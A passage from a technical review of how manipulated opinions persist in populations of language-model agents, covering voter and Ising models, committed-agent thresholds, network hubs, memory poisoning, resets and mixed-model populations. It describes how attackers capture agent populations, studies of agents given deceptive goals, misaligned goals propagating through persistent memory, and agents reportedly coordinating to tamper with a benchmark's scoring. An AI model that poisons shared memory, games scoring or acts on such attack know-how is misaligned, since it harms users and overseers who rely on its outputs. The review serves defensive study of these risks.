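The steady states are the same for any s below 1, but every change takes 1/(1 − s) times as long as it does with s = 0. With β = 0.8 and no bias, a small deviation halves every 3.5 rounds when s = 0 and every 35 rounds when s = 0.9. In the second case, more than half of the manipulation's effect would remain at the end of a thirty-round experiment, even though the population has only one steady state.

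Agents can also follow different rules for adopting an opinion and for keeping it, which can change the steady states as well as how quickly opinions change. Banerjee and Moghaddas measured the two rules separately. In their experiments, a consensus remained after the committed agents left, and they attribute this to the rule for keeping an opinion.

### Agents that grow more reluctant to switch

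Physicists have studied a longer-lasting kind of memory by adding ageing to the voter model. *Decelerating microdynamics can accelerate macrodynamics in the voter model* (Stark, Tessone and Schweitzer, 2007) gives each voter an inertia ν, which multiplies its chance of copying a neighbour by 1 − ν. A voter's inertia starts at zero when it switches opinion and grows the longer it keeps that opinion, up to a maximum below one.

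If all voters had the same fixed inertia, everything would simply take 1/(1 − ν) times as long. With ageing, the average opinion starts to move. Let x be the share of agents at A, and let ν_A and ν_B be the average inertia of the agents at A and at B. The equation that Stark and colleagues derive for a large, fully connected population can be written as

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(ν_A − ν_B)

An opinion gains holders when its current holders are less likely to switch than those who disagree. Agents in the majority meet fewer agents who disagree, so they tend to keep their opinion longer and build up more inertia, which makes the majority grow further. In a fully connected population of N agents, the time to unanimity grows as ln N, compared with N in the plain voter model.

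Making individuals slower to switch can therefore speed up consensus, but only up to a point. As Stark and colleagues made inertia build up faster, the time to consensus first fell and then rose, because the remaining minority also became reluctant to switch.

For an adversary, ageing means that the length of an attack matters. Newly converted agents have little inertia, while those that never gave in have a lot. In *Slower is faster* (2009), the same three researchers use a simpler rule, in which inertia is zero just after a switch and ν from the next update on. We can apply this rule to a large population with ν = 0.9 in which an attack has just converted some long-standing A agents all at once:

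- If 60% are now at B, the agents at A regain the majority within a round and eventually win.
- If 70% are now at B, A's share recovers from 30% to about 44%, but by then the converts have built up inertia too, and B wins.

If the adversary holds the converts at B for another three rounds, about 95% of them will have gone through an update and gained full inertia. After that, even a 60% majority is enough for B to win. In Magistrali and Shani's triage task, by contrast, a longer attack had no additional effect because the agents' memories were soon full.

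How reluctance grows over long periods also matters. Peralta, Khalil and Toral (2019), in *Ordering dynamics in the voter model with aging*, let the probability of copying depend on the number of updates since an agent last switched, which they call its age. The outcomes in a large, fully connected population are:

| Probability of copying as age increases | What happens to a B majority |
|---|---|
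| Stays constant | Keeps its size |
| Rises | Shrinks to an even split |
| Falls to a level above zero | Grows exponentially fast towards unanimity |
| Falls to zero in proportion to 1/age | Grows towards unanimity, but ever more slowly |
| Falls to zero faster than 1/age | Freezes before reaching unanimity |

Freezing occurs because some agents stop copying for good. If the probability of copying starts at one half and halves with every update, an agent that has just switched has a 29% chance of never copying anyone again, even if everyone around it disagrees. The final split then depends on where the population started. *Analytical and numerical treatment of continuous ageing in the voter model* (2022) derives the same result for ageing in continuous time. An attack on such a population could permanently shift the split without producing a consensus.

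Ageing can also protect a majority against independent choices. In the ordinary noisy voter model, a large population always drifts back to an even split. If agents copy less as they age, the population can keep a majority as long as independent choices are rare enough. Llabrés, Oliver-Bonafoux and colleagues (2024) found in *Complete aging in the noisy voter model enhances consensus formation* that the majority can withstand more independent choices if agents also become less likely to make them as they age.

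Whether language-model agents age in this sense depends on the model and the opinion. Ashery and colleagues measured how often a Llama 3.1 70B agent switched between two letters, Q and M, after its first few encounters. After one successful match on M, it switched to Q 1.0% of the time, and after two only 0.1%, as ageing would predict. For Q, however, the chance of switching rose from 0.3% after one match to 1.1% after two. Two matches are too few to establish a trend, but the difference fits what happened in whole populations of these agents, which kept M and abandoned Q without any outside push. An agent with five memory slots also can't keep becoming less likely to switch, because a sixth match only replaces an earlier one.

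### What can a five-encounter memory sustain?

Flint and colleagues extended the theory to agents with this kind of memory. Let x_k be the share of agents in memory state k, and let P_k(i, j) be the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k when it meets an agent in state j. In a very large population where anyone can meet anyone,

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

The sum adds up all the encounters that put an agent into state k, and the −x_k term accounts for agents that leave it. This gives 1,365 linked equations, one for each possible memory state, instead of a single equation for m. The probabilities come from the language model itself, so there is no need to assume a tanh curve or proportional copying.

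In nearly all the cases that Flint and colleagues solved, the only steady states they found were the two unanimous ones, in which all ten words in every agent's memory (five of its own and five from partners) are the same. They call the word that large populations settle on "strong" and the other one "weak", and they calculated whether a small disturbance of each unanimous state grows or dies out. They didn't simulate an adversary that leaves, but their results imply what would happen if one had pushed a large population to the weak word:

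| Stable unanimous states | Where it occurs | After the adversary leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Many combinations of model and word pair | The weak word stays if the attack has changed enough memories |
| Only the strong word | Many combinations of model and word pair | The strong word returns if any trace of it remains |
| Neither | Llama with "less" and "more" | The population returns to a mixture of both words |

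When both states are stable, whether the manipulated state lasts depends on the agents' memories as well as their latest choices. An adversary that leaves as soon as most agents say the weak word may fail, because many of them still remember several encounters with the strong word. Once the weak word has taken over, though, the agents' own interactions keep adding it to their memories, so the population can keep using it long after every entry from the adversary has disappeared.

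When only the strong word is stable, a complete takeover by the weak word could still last, as unanimity does in the biased voter model. Flint and colleagues call the unanimous states absorbing, but this is strictly true only if an agent that remembers only one word never says the other. Suppose such an agent says the other word once in 10,000 choices. A population of 24 makes 48 choices per round, so the strong word would reappear about every 200 rounds. In a population of 10,000, it would reappear about twice per round, and the weak word would soon disappear.

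In some cases, such as Qwen agents choosing between "husband" and "wife", unanimity on the weak word is neither clearly stable nor clearly unstable, so a population could take a long time to leave it. Flint and colleagues ended each simulation when 98% of recent encounters were matches, so we can't tell from the runs that reached a weak word how long it would have lasted.

Small populations often settle on the weak word even without an adversary. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", they settled on the strong word, "African", 60% of the time with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and almost always with 1,000. If ten agents agree on the weak word, that is therefore little evidence that anyone manipulated them.

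A longer memory doesn't necessarily make this kind of population harder to change. Flint and colleagues saw the same general behaviour with other memory lengths. On networks, however, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found that more competing conventions survived when memories were longer, because groups of agents that interacted mostly with one another kept their own. A manipulated opinion could survive in such a group even after the rest of the population had recovered.

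### How many committed agents does it take?

Ashery and colleagues measured how many committed agents it took to overturn a convention when every agent's memory contained only that convention. The threshold ranged from 2% of all agents, for a Llama 3 70B population that held its weak word, to 67%, for a Llama 2 70B population. The ratio of committed to ordinary agents (z) therefore ranged from 0.02 to 2. Overturning the strong word took more committed agents than overturning the weak one.

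The two extremes aren't fully comparable. Llama 3 agents remembered three encounters and were in populations of 48, where 2% is a single agent. The other models' agents remembered five encounters and were in populations of 24. For those models, a group of committed agents also had to succeed within thirty rounds to count as large enough. A smaller group might have succeeded later, so some of these thresholds may be too high. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, found that thresholds also depend on the committed agents' positions in the network.

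These thresholds don't show whether the new convention lasts after the committed agents leave. If a single agent can tip a population from its weak word to its strong one, the change will probably last, because the population already tended toward the strong word. A change from the strong word to the weak one may not last, even though it takes a much larger attack.

### Do single agents hold on to what they were persuaded of?

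A population can keep an opinion that each agent would drop when alone. To separate the group's influence from persistence within each agent, we need to know how long persuasion lasts in a single agent.

*Persuaded but Not Aligned*, presented in 2026, describes a relapse test based on the game Among Us, in which some players secretly work against the rest. The researchers gave agents deceptive goals, presented them with a moral argument against those goals, and then observed them under neutral prompts. During the conversation, 69% of agents accepted the argument, but only 46% kept cooperating after the pressure ended. Almost all the agents whose later behavior didn't match their response had accepted the argument and then failed to cooperate, so about a third of those that accepted it relapsed.

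This persuasion was meant to improve the agents' behaviour. When the researchers tried to worsen it instead, what agents said they accepted accurately predicted what they did later. An adversary's persuasion may therefore last longer than a defender's, at least in this game. That would make recovery harder than the relapse rate of one third suggests.

Long conversations can also change an agent's opinions. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), Geng, Chen and colleagues asked models a question, gave them a task that filled their context, and then asked the question again. After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9%. Reading long political texts changed 27.2% of Grok 4's answers to political questions, even though nobody was trying to persuade it. The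 researchers chose safety questions on which models disagreed, so the rates would probably be lower for questions with a clearer answer.

Actions changed too, though not always by the same amount. GPT-5 changed its choice of action in 40.6% of cases after a debate. In a test of one-sided persuasion, stated beliefs changed mostly in the early rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on. An experimenter who asks agents only for their opinions could therefore miss part of the effect.

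Geng and colleagues measured these shifts immediately, while the whole conversation was still in the model's context, so the influence was still present. They leave open how long the shifts last. Removing the influence selectively may be difficult. In a small test, the researchers masked the 200 sentences most relevant to each topic in conservative texts, and Grok 4 still changed 90% of its answers, so the effect seems to come from the text as a whole.

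### When does a reset work?

If an agent's weights are fixed, restoring its entire input to what it was before the attack restores its old behaviour, apart from random variation. *Layered Mutability* (2026) makes this point about one of its own planned controls, where the model has its original self-description and an empty memory, and so receives the same input as an agent that nobody ever changed. The effects of manipulation can therefore outlast a reset only if the reset leaves some of the changed input in place.

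A manipulated state often survives an ordinary reset. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) took questions that small models answered correctly in a clean context, pressured the models to accept a wrong answer, and then reset the conversation. Afterwards, Qwen2.5 1.5B got 85% of these questions wrong on one benchmark and 79% on another, and Mistral 7B got 80% wrong on the second. The reset must have left part of the conversation in place, because the models would have answered correctly again with an empty context. The published percentages imply that Qwen answered only about half of all questions on one benchmark and a quarter on the other correctly before any pressure, so stronger models may recover better.

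A reset can make recovery harder if it clears the conversation but keeps the agent's notes. In *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026), researchers altered facts in an agent's notes while it worked on a task. The agent often noticed the contradiction as long as the original search results were still in its context. After a reset that kept the altered fact but discarded the search results, the agent never recovered.

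*Layered Mutability* reports a possible example of the same problem. Researchers edited an agent's description of itself, let it build up fifty memories, and then restored the original description. The agent's behaviour remained almost as far from its starting point as it had been before the restoration. The memories may have preserved the change, but they may also have moved the agent to new topics, and the researchers treat the run as preliminary.

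### Memories that outlast the conversation

Many agents now keep notes from one session to the next. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna, using five different memory systems, behaved on ordinary tasks after encountering a single piece of contaminated text. In the basic version of the test, the unwanted behaviour appeared in 8% to 21% of later tasks, depending on the memory system.

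In sequences of up to sixty sessions, the effect faded in four of the five systems but didn't disappear. In the fifth, Letta, it stayed at about 15% of tasks, probably because Letta gives the agent part of its memory in every session. But when the researchers first filled the memories with about fifty harmless conversations, the effect weakened in every system and vanished in Letta. So how long an influence lasts depends on what else is in the memory, and a test that starts with an empty memory may overestimate the danger.

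The contaminated material also spread within the stores, because agents that acted on it sometimes wrote it into new notes. In the basic test, 18% to 40% of the later sessions that retrieved contaminated material got at least some of it from new or rewritten notes, so deleting only the original entry would not have protected those sessions. Agents in a naming game refill their memories with a manipulated word in a similar way, but here one agent can do it alone.

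Adding more notes doesn't reliably remove a manipulated goal either. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026), a misaligned agent wrote a goal into a persistent memory, which up to 100 unrelated sessions then used and could add notes to but not delete them from. The goal often remained effective. It failed to persist in three cases, each with a different model, and these were the three scenarios with the greatest potential for harm. Agents may be more likely to reject a stored goal when it is obviously dangerous. If so, milder manipulation would last longer.

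How agents read their memory also matters. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) compared Hermes, which automatically adds its memory to the prompt at the start of each session, with OpenClaw, which searches its memory only when the agent decides to. Once contaminated text was in memory, it influenced later OpenClaw sessions 17% of the time on average, and Hermes sessions considerably more often.

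Checking the stored text for harmful content may not be enough. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026), agents summarised hostile conversations, and an automatic classifier rated every summary in 200 runs as acceptable. Agents that read these summaries still wrote significantly more toxic responses than agents that read summaries of neutral conversations.

Deleting too many memories also does harm. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) describes a repair method that weakens suspicious memories and then restores the harmless ones among them. Without the second step, one agent's accuracy was 67%, compared with 85% at the best setting. Another agent's accuracy was 38% instead of 61%, and one form of the unwanted behaviour came back in every test.

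All these experiments follow one agent, or a chain of agents that inherit the same notes. For a population, the main question is whether agents share a memory store. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that private memories limit how far contamination can spread, while a shared store or common summary can affect many agents at once. The review found no destructive outbreak of this kind in real use. In a population with private stores, a contaminated agent resembles a committed agent that still belongs to the group, and removing the adversary's own accounts would not remove it.

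### When the weights change

None of the population experiments described so far changed the agents' weights. But developers may train a model on records of its agents' conversations, and if these include a successful attack, the next version could be biased towards the manipulated opinion from the start. Clearing every memory and document would not remove that bias.

Even a small reduction in bias from training could let the next attack last where the previous one faded. With β = 2 and a bias of 0.3 towards A, a large population has no lasting B state, because the bias exceeds the spinodal limit of 0.266. If training reduced the bias to 0.2, agents would still prefer A and an unattacked population would look much the same, with m at about +0.98 instead of +0.99, but the population would have a second stable state at B. Training may also affect behaviour beyond the topic of the attack. Geng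 and colleagues cite 2025 work by Betley and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it misaligned more broadly.

An experimenter can test whether the weights have changed in this way by giving new agents empty memories and the original prompts, then measuring their response curve across the whole range of m. Watching a population return to A from an even split would not be enough, because it would return to A with either bias.

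## Do networks, arguments and mixed populations change the prediction?

Networks, arguments and mixed populations can change the prediction, mostly by changing the agents' bias or how steeply they respond to one another. On an uneven network, a few well-connected committed agents can have as much influence as many less connected ones. Visible arguments can shift both a population's usual opinion and its response to an attack, and mixing agents with different biases makes a lasting manipulated state less likely. Most of the evidence is about how attacks succeed, so we often have to infer what happens after they end.

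### Counting connections instead of agents

Passaro and colleagues used the answer probabilities that Flint and colleagues had extracted from four models (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4) to simulate agents that meet only their neighbours on a network. As in the earlier naming games, paired agents try to choose the same word from two options, and each agent remembers its last five encounters. The populations had between 1,000 and 100,000 agents.

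The attack tests used 10,000 agents. Every ordinary agent began with a memory full of one word, and committed agents promoted the other word. The tipping threshold was the smallest share of all agents that had to be committed to convert the population in at least half of the runs. The table gives the median threshold on two networks. On the uneven network, most agents have fewer than ten neighbours, but a few have up to 100.

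| Position of the committed agents | Uneven network | More even network |
|---|---|---|
| Best-connected agents (hubs) | 3% | 6% |
| Random agents | 16% | 13% |
| Least-connected agents | 35% | 15% |

These thresholds nearly coincide if we count connections instead of agents. On the uneven network, the best-connected 2.5% of agents have 55 neighbours on average, compared with 8.6 for the whole population, so they hold about 16% of all connection ends. A random 16% of agents hold the same share. The least-connected 35%, most of which have only four neighbours, hold about 17%. On the more even network, all three thresholds come to about 13% of the connection ends.

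This makes sense because the simulation picks a random connection for each encounter, so an agent with ten times as many neighbours has ten times as many encounters. In the voter model, too, an agent's weight in the final outcome is proportional to its number of neighbours. To judge how exposed a population is, a defender should therefore consider the share of encounters an attacker could control more than the number of accounts the attacker holds.

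### What the thresholds imply for persistence

Passaro and colleagues never withdrew the committed agents, but some populations started with only the disfavoured word in memory, which is the state a completely successful attack would leave them in. If such a population abandons that word with no committed agents present, the effect of such an attack would not last after the committed agents were withdrawn.

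That happened in only two cases, both with Llama. Populations that started with "short" switched to "tall" on every network, and those that started with "her" switched to "his" on every network except the fully connected one. On two word pairs, large, fully connected Llama populations settle into a mixture. For the remaining models and word pairs, at least half of the populations kept the word they started with, though in some cases only just. In six of nine Llama pairs, between one and 32 committed agents out of 10,000 were enough to overturn the disfavoured word.

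The next table compares the median thresholds for an attack on the favoured word and for a push back towards it. Thresholds are again shares of all agents, and the committed agents are in random positions. "Sparse" means a random network in which every agent has four neighbours.

| Model | Attack, fully connected | Attack, sparse | Push back, fully connected | Push back, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
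| GPT-4o | 17% | 12% | 10% | 5% |
| Phi-4 | 29% | 13% | 26% | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 44% | 42% | 23% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24% | 31% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

As in the Ising model, repairing a population takes fewer agents than attacking it. For Phi-4, a sparse network more than halves the number of agents needed for each. For QwQ, it greatly reduces the number needed for the repair but barely changes the number needed for the attack. A defender that controls hubs would need even fewer agents.

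Changing the network can reverse which word a population favours. Large, fully connected GPT-4o populations choosing between "she" and "he" always settled on "she". On the sparse network, "he" won 95% of runs with 10,000 agents and every run with 100,000. The population's bias would therefore hinder an attacker promoting "he" on the fully connected network but help them on the sparse one.

Stable neighbourhoods also affect whether a population agrees, and the average response curve doesn't capture this. Fully connected Llama populations of 1,000 or more never agreed on either "young" or "old", but populations on the sparse network always did. When the researchers reshuffled every agent's neighbours before each encounter, the sparse populations also failed to agree.

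A manipulated opinion should also last longer on sparse random networks than on the square grids discussed earlier. On a grid, a patch of dissenters can spread once it is large enough, because its edge grows more slowly than its area. A square patch of 100 agents has 40 connections to the outside. On a random network where everyone has four neighbours, 100 connected agents typically have about 200. The edge there grows as fast as the patch, so a weak bias gives a large patch no better chance of spreading than a small one. For Ising-like agents, the exponentially long lifetime predicted for fully connected populations should therefore hold better on these networks than on grids.

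### Why another experiment found that networks hardly matter

Dhayalkar's *Network Topology Does Not Matter* reaches almost the opposite conclusion. Dhayalkar asked eight small models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, how likely a statement was to be true, and then told them another agent's estimate. Averaging would put the new estimate between the agent's own and its peer's, but across 73,080 exchanges, 22% to 68% of new estimates fell outside that range, depending on the model. When the two original estimates differed by at least 30 percentage points, the agent moved away from its peer's estimate 5% to 24% of the time.

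Dhayalkar then used the measured responses to simulate 10,000 agents on 27 networks for thirty rounds. The network's connectivity explained none of the variation in the final average. In real populations of twelve agents, changing the network moved the final estimate for false claims by at most 11 points, whereas changing the model moved it by up to 82.

Drift, a small shift that each exchange adds on average, decided the outcome. Drift can erase the effect of a manipulation even if no agent resists it. If an attack lowers the average estimate from 80% to 40% and each later round adds two points, the average is back at 80% after twenty rounds. Drift can also make a manipulation appear to last. If each round subtracts two points, the average would have ended near zero without an attack, but after an attack that lowers it, the low average looks like a permanent effect of the attack.

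The simulations also indicate how much of a temporary shift would survive, since a finished attack amounts to a different start. Dhayalkar started populations from different average estimates and measured how strongly the final average depended on the start. For three models, the start hardly affected the final average. For four others, a ten-point difference at the start shrank to between 1.7 and 4.9 points after thirty rounds. The eighth model, Qwen2.5 3B, drifted so little that more of the difference remained.

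Wording also affected where populations ended up. With the same network and starting estimates, Qwen2.5 3B populations ended at an average of 30% when agents wrote assertively and 61% when they hedged. An attacker or defender could therefore move the point to which a population returns by changing only the message format.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because in both the network usually had little effect on where an undisturbed population ended up. Passaro and colleagues found that the same word won most runs on every network in 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement. The network did affect how many agents an attacker needed, but Dhayalkar tested only shares of up to 10%, which is below the typical thresholds for randomly placed agents in the naming game.

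The tasks differ too. Agents in the naming game earn points for matching and have no correct answer to return to. Dhayalkar's agents judge claims, receive no reward for agreeing and can answer anywhere on a scale, so a committed agent can shift its neighbours slightly without converting them.

That may be why committed agents mostly prevented agreement. When they made up a tenth of the population, they moved the final average by at most 15 points, but the share of Llama populations that agreed fell from 100% to zero. The definition of agreement may have contributed to that drop. Dhayalkar required the standard deviation of the estimates to be below 12 points, and the committed agents always answered 95%. If the calculation included them, a population would fail the test whenever all the other agents agreed on a value below 55%.

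### Do visible reasons protect a population?

In all of Magistrali and Shani's recovery tests, the honest agents could not see one another's reasons. In other experiments, each agent's memory also contained a one-sentence reason for its partner's choice.

On the alert with one missing log record, three attackers raised the honest agents' dismissal rate from 26% to 47% when the honest agents' reasons were hidden. When the reasons were visible, the rate fell from 43% to 41%. The attack had a smaller effect with visible reasons in all eight paired comparisons. But visible reasons had raised dismissals from 26% to 43% before any attack, so the final rates differed by only six points. When the attackers gave no reasons of their own, dismissals rose by 7 points with the honest agents' reasons hidden and 1 point with them visible, which suggests that honest reasons mainly weakened the attackers'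 argument.

The researchers then ran a stricter test on the main alert. They let six populations interact for 15 rounds, then continued each from the same state both with and without six attackers. They also compared genuine reasons with hidden ones and with random words of the same length. They again counted a population as captured when a large majority for dismissal lasted three rounds.

| Honest agents' reasons | Dismissals without attackers | Dismissals with attackers | Increase | Captured within 60 rounds of attack | Mean rounds to capture (60 if never captured) |
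|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 55.9% | 69.9% | 14.0 points | 6 of 6 | 19.7 |
| Genuine | 62.0% | 64.8% | 2.8 points | 6 of 6 | 16.5 |
| Random words | 37.1% | 51.0% | 14.0 points | 1 of 6 | 55.5 |

Populations that read genuine reasons were captured much sooner than those that read random words, even though genuine reasons reduced the effect of the attack by four fifths. This happened because genuine reasons raised the usual dismissal rate to 62%, so ordinary fluctuations could be enough for a population to meet the definition of capture. Even without attackers, five of the six populations with genuine reasons met that definition at some point. In terms of the earlier models, the reasons seem to have shifted the agents' bias towards dismissal while making them respond less to the attackers.

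For persistence, the small increase is the more relevant result. If genuine reasons make agents less responsive to one another, a second stable state becomes less likely. But agents that the attackers have won over would also write reasons for dismissal, and those reasons would keep circulating after the attackers left. Nobody has tested which effect is stronger. The honest reasons in the first visibility experiments were imperfect, since about one in six decisions came with no reason and the software rewrote some reasons to fit an action it had drawn at random.

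### Agents anchored to their first belief

An agent may keep returning to what it believed before it heard from anyone else. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen described this in a 1990 model of human groups, which Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, apply to language-model agents. Agent i's next belief is

b_i(t+1) = γ s_i + (1 − γ)[α b_i(t) + (1 − α) Σ_j w_ij b_j(t)]

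Here s_i is the agent's initial belief, b_i(t) is its current belief, and the weights w_ij, which add up to one, describe how much each neighbour influences it. The anchor, γ, is the weight on the initial belief. Of the remaining weight, a fraction α goes to the agent's own current belief.

Without an anchor (γ = 0), agents only average current beliefs. A single agent that never changes its mind eventually converts everyone connected to it, and when it leaves, the others keep its belief. If γ is above zero, every update also includes the agents' initial beliefs. A shift shared by all agents then shrinks by a fraction γ each round, so with γ = 0.1 it halves about every seven rounds. This figure comes from the equation, not from an experiment.

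Abedini and colleagues fitted the rule to groups of four to eight agents that discussed multiple-choice questions for ten rounds. For six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, it explained 85% to 98% of the variation in beliefs. When they fitted it only to data up to round seven, it still explained 77% to 97% of the variation in the last three rounds.

They also placed one attacker in groups of six. The attacker turned 65% of initially correct answers into wrong ones at the centre of a star-shaped network, 33% in a fully connected group and 24% at the edge of a star. The equation predicts this order. For example, if γ = 0.1, α = 0.5 and agents paid equal attention to all their neighbours, the attacker would account for 85%, 56% and 42% of the group's average final belief, respectively.

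The good fit is only weak evidence that such groups would recover. The rule is linear, like the weighted averages that Probine and colleagues fitted, so it can't represent two stable states. A group with two stable states could also look linear for ten rounds if it stayed near one of them.

An anchor's effect also depends on when the agent forms it. In these experiments, every agent answered once before reading anyone else's message. If an agent joins during an attack and treats the first opinion it picks up as its own, the anchor will protect the manipulated opinion.

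Magistrali and Shani tested something similar to a strong anchor by averaging each agent's usual probability of dismissal with the probability it would give without memory. Averaging halves the response slope, so even agents with β = 2 could no longer sustain two states. In a pilot with two populations, the attackers captured neither within sixty rounds, but averaging reduced the attack's effect by only 1.6 points.

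### Populations that mix models

De Marzo and colleagues ran each population on a single model. Real systems often combine several models, which can differ in both conformity strength and bias on the same question.

If every agent sees all the others' opinions without knowing which model gave them, the population's response curve is the average of the individual curves. Suppose some agents have β = 2 and others β = 0.8, all with a bias of 0.1 towards A. A large population with only β = 2 agents can stay at B, while one with only β = 0.8 agents always returns to A. A large mixed population can stay at B as long as fewer than about 47% of its agents have β = 0.8, so adding enough of these weaker conformers can make a vulnerable population recover.

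Differences in bias have a similar effect. Physicists study them with the random-field Ising model, in which each atom has its own built-in bias toward one direction. James Sethna and colleagues used it in 1993 to explain why some magnets reverse in one large jump and others in many small ones.

The mechanism is easiest to see without random noise. Suppose each of fifty agents answers A if the collective opinion m, its own bias and an adversary's field add up to more than zero. All fifty start at A, and the adversary slowly strengthens a field towards B. The agent with the weakest bias towards A switches first, which lowers m by 0.04. If the next agent's bias is less than 0.04 higher, it switches too, and its switch may trigger another. When the biases lie close together, the whole population switches to B in one avalanche, and the adversary can then weaken the field considerably without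 any agent switching back.

If neighbouring biases are all more than 0.04 apart, one agent's switch does not trigger another, and the adversary has to strengthen the field again to switch the next agent. As the adversary withdraws the field, the agents switch back one by one at the same field strengths at which they first switched, so the population has no hysteresis.

In a large, fully connected population with normally distributed biases and no noise, hysteresis disappears once the standard deviation of the biases exceeds √(2/π), or about 0.80. Noise lowers this limit, to about 0.67 for β = 2. An average bias against the manipulated opinion lowers it further. With β = 2 and an average bias of 0.1, the B state moves from m = −0.93 for identical agents to −0.83 for a standard deviation of 0.3, and disappears at a standard deviation of about 0.41. If agents see only a few neighbours, some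 hysteresis can survive without a large jump, because small groups can hold on to an opinion separately.

Experiments partly support this account. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026) uses an Ising-type model to explain how small initial biases grow when agents debate. In one experiment, ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents chose stock portfolios. At low sampling temperatures, they agreed on a strong concentration in US stocks within one or two rounds, but at higher temperatures they didn't. Okawa reports that using different kinds of agents suppressed biased agreement by smoothing the transition, as the random-field model would predict. This is only indirect evidence about how populations leave a biased state, because it concerns the transition into one.

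Mixed populations also seem to agree more slowly. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), single-model populations converged faster and more predictably than mixed ones, in which influence was highly asymmetric.

Averaging response curves works only if agents react similarly to every model's messages. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of agents that classified the same text, for example as sarcastic or literal. When they disagreed, one read the other's answer and explanation, then decided again. The researchers scored influence from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the largest possible shift) and repeated every step ten times to allow for chance.

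The listener's model mattered more than the speaker's. Average scores varied almost twice as much between listeners (standard deviation 0.19) as between speakers (0.10). Gemma 3 27B, whose population kept its manipulated opinion in the removal experiment, was the most easily influenced listener on all three tasks, with average scores of 0.78 to 0.89. Yet it almost always gave the same answer when asked a question repeatedly, so it was sure of its own answers.

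Models still responded somewhat differently depending on which model was speaking. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was 17% to 79% less responsive to other models than to copies of itself, depending on the task, while Llama 3.3 70B was 13% to 27% more responsive. So the average of curves measured in single-model populations is a reasonable first estimate for a mixed population, but it could be wrong near the spinodal. Laustsen and colleagues measured only single exchanges, so we can't tell from their results whether a mixed population would hold an opinion after its promoters left.

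### Turnover and outside evidence

In a population without memory, replacing agents matters only if newcomers answer before reading the others' opinions. A newcomer that reads them first behaves exactly like the agent it replaced, but one that first answers on its own reintroduces the original bias. Suppose β = 2, the bias is 0.1, and operators replace five of every fifty agents each round with newcomers that answer first. The B state then moves from m = −0.93 to −0.78. If operators replace about twelve of every fifty, it disappears. Even slow turnover of this kind would end a unanimity that lasts only because nobody mentions the other option any more.

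In the recovery tests by Magistrali and Shani, average behaviour recovered with or without new agents, so they may not be necessary. Switching a whole population to a new model is a bigger change than adding new agents, since it can alter the conformity strength as well as the bias.

New evidence from outside the population changes the bias. Magistrali and Shani wrote six versions of their security alert. The probability that an agent on its own dismissed the alert ranged from 1%, when the logs were incomplete, to 89%, when network records proved that no data had left. We can convert these probabilities into biases for hypothetical agents with β = 2. An agent alone faces no majority, so its expected opinion is tanh(βh). The six versions then correspond to biases between −1.1 and +0.5, where positive values favour dismissal.

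Three of the six versions, with dismissal probabilities of 34%, 39% and 65%, fall within the spinodal limit of 0.266, so the population can have a second stable state. On the other three, the evidence is strong enough that a population would return to its preferred answer after any attack. A manipulated opinion should therefore last longest on ambiguous questions, where it is also hardest to show that the population is wrong.

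News that supports the manipulated opinion and arrives during an attack can mislead an experimenter in the same way as the shared document described earlier. The population may keep that opinion after the attack ends only because the news has changed its bias.

### Populations outside experiments

The removal experiments described so far all used populations that researchers set up for the purpose. Passaro and colleagues point to larger ones. Hundreds of thousands of agents have formed communities on Moltbook, a social network for agents, and groups of dozens maintain shared institutions in a continuously running environment called Emergence World. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files while coordinating projects to tamper with the scoring of a benchmark. These cases show that agents interact at scale, but none includes measurements of a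 collective opinion before and after someone removed an influence on it.

Such measurements would be hard to interpret even if they existed. While researchers waited for a population to recover, agents would join and leave, operators would update models and new evidence would arrive, and any of these could change the bias. Researchers would need a similar population that nobody had attacked to compare it with, or at least response curves from the same agents before and after the attack. They would also need to know which agents read which others, because removing a hub changes the network as well as removing the hub's influence.
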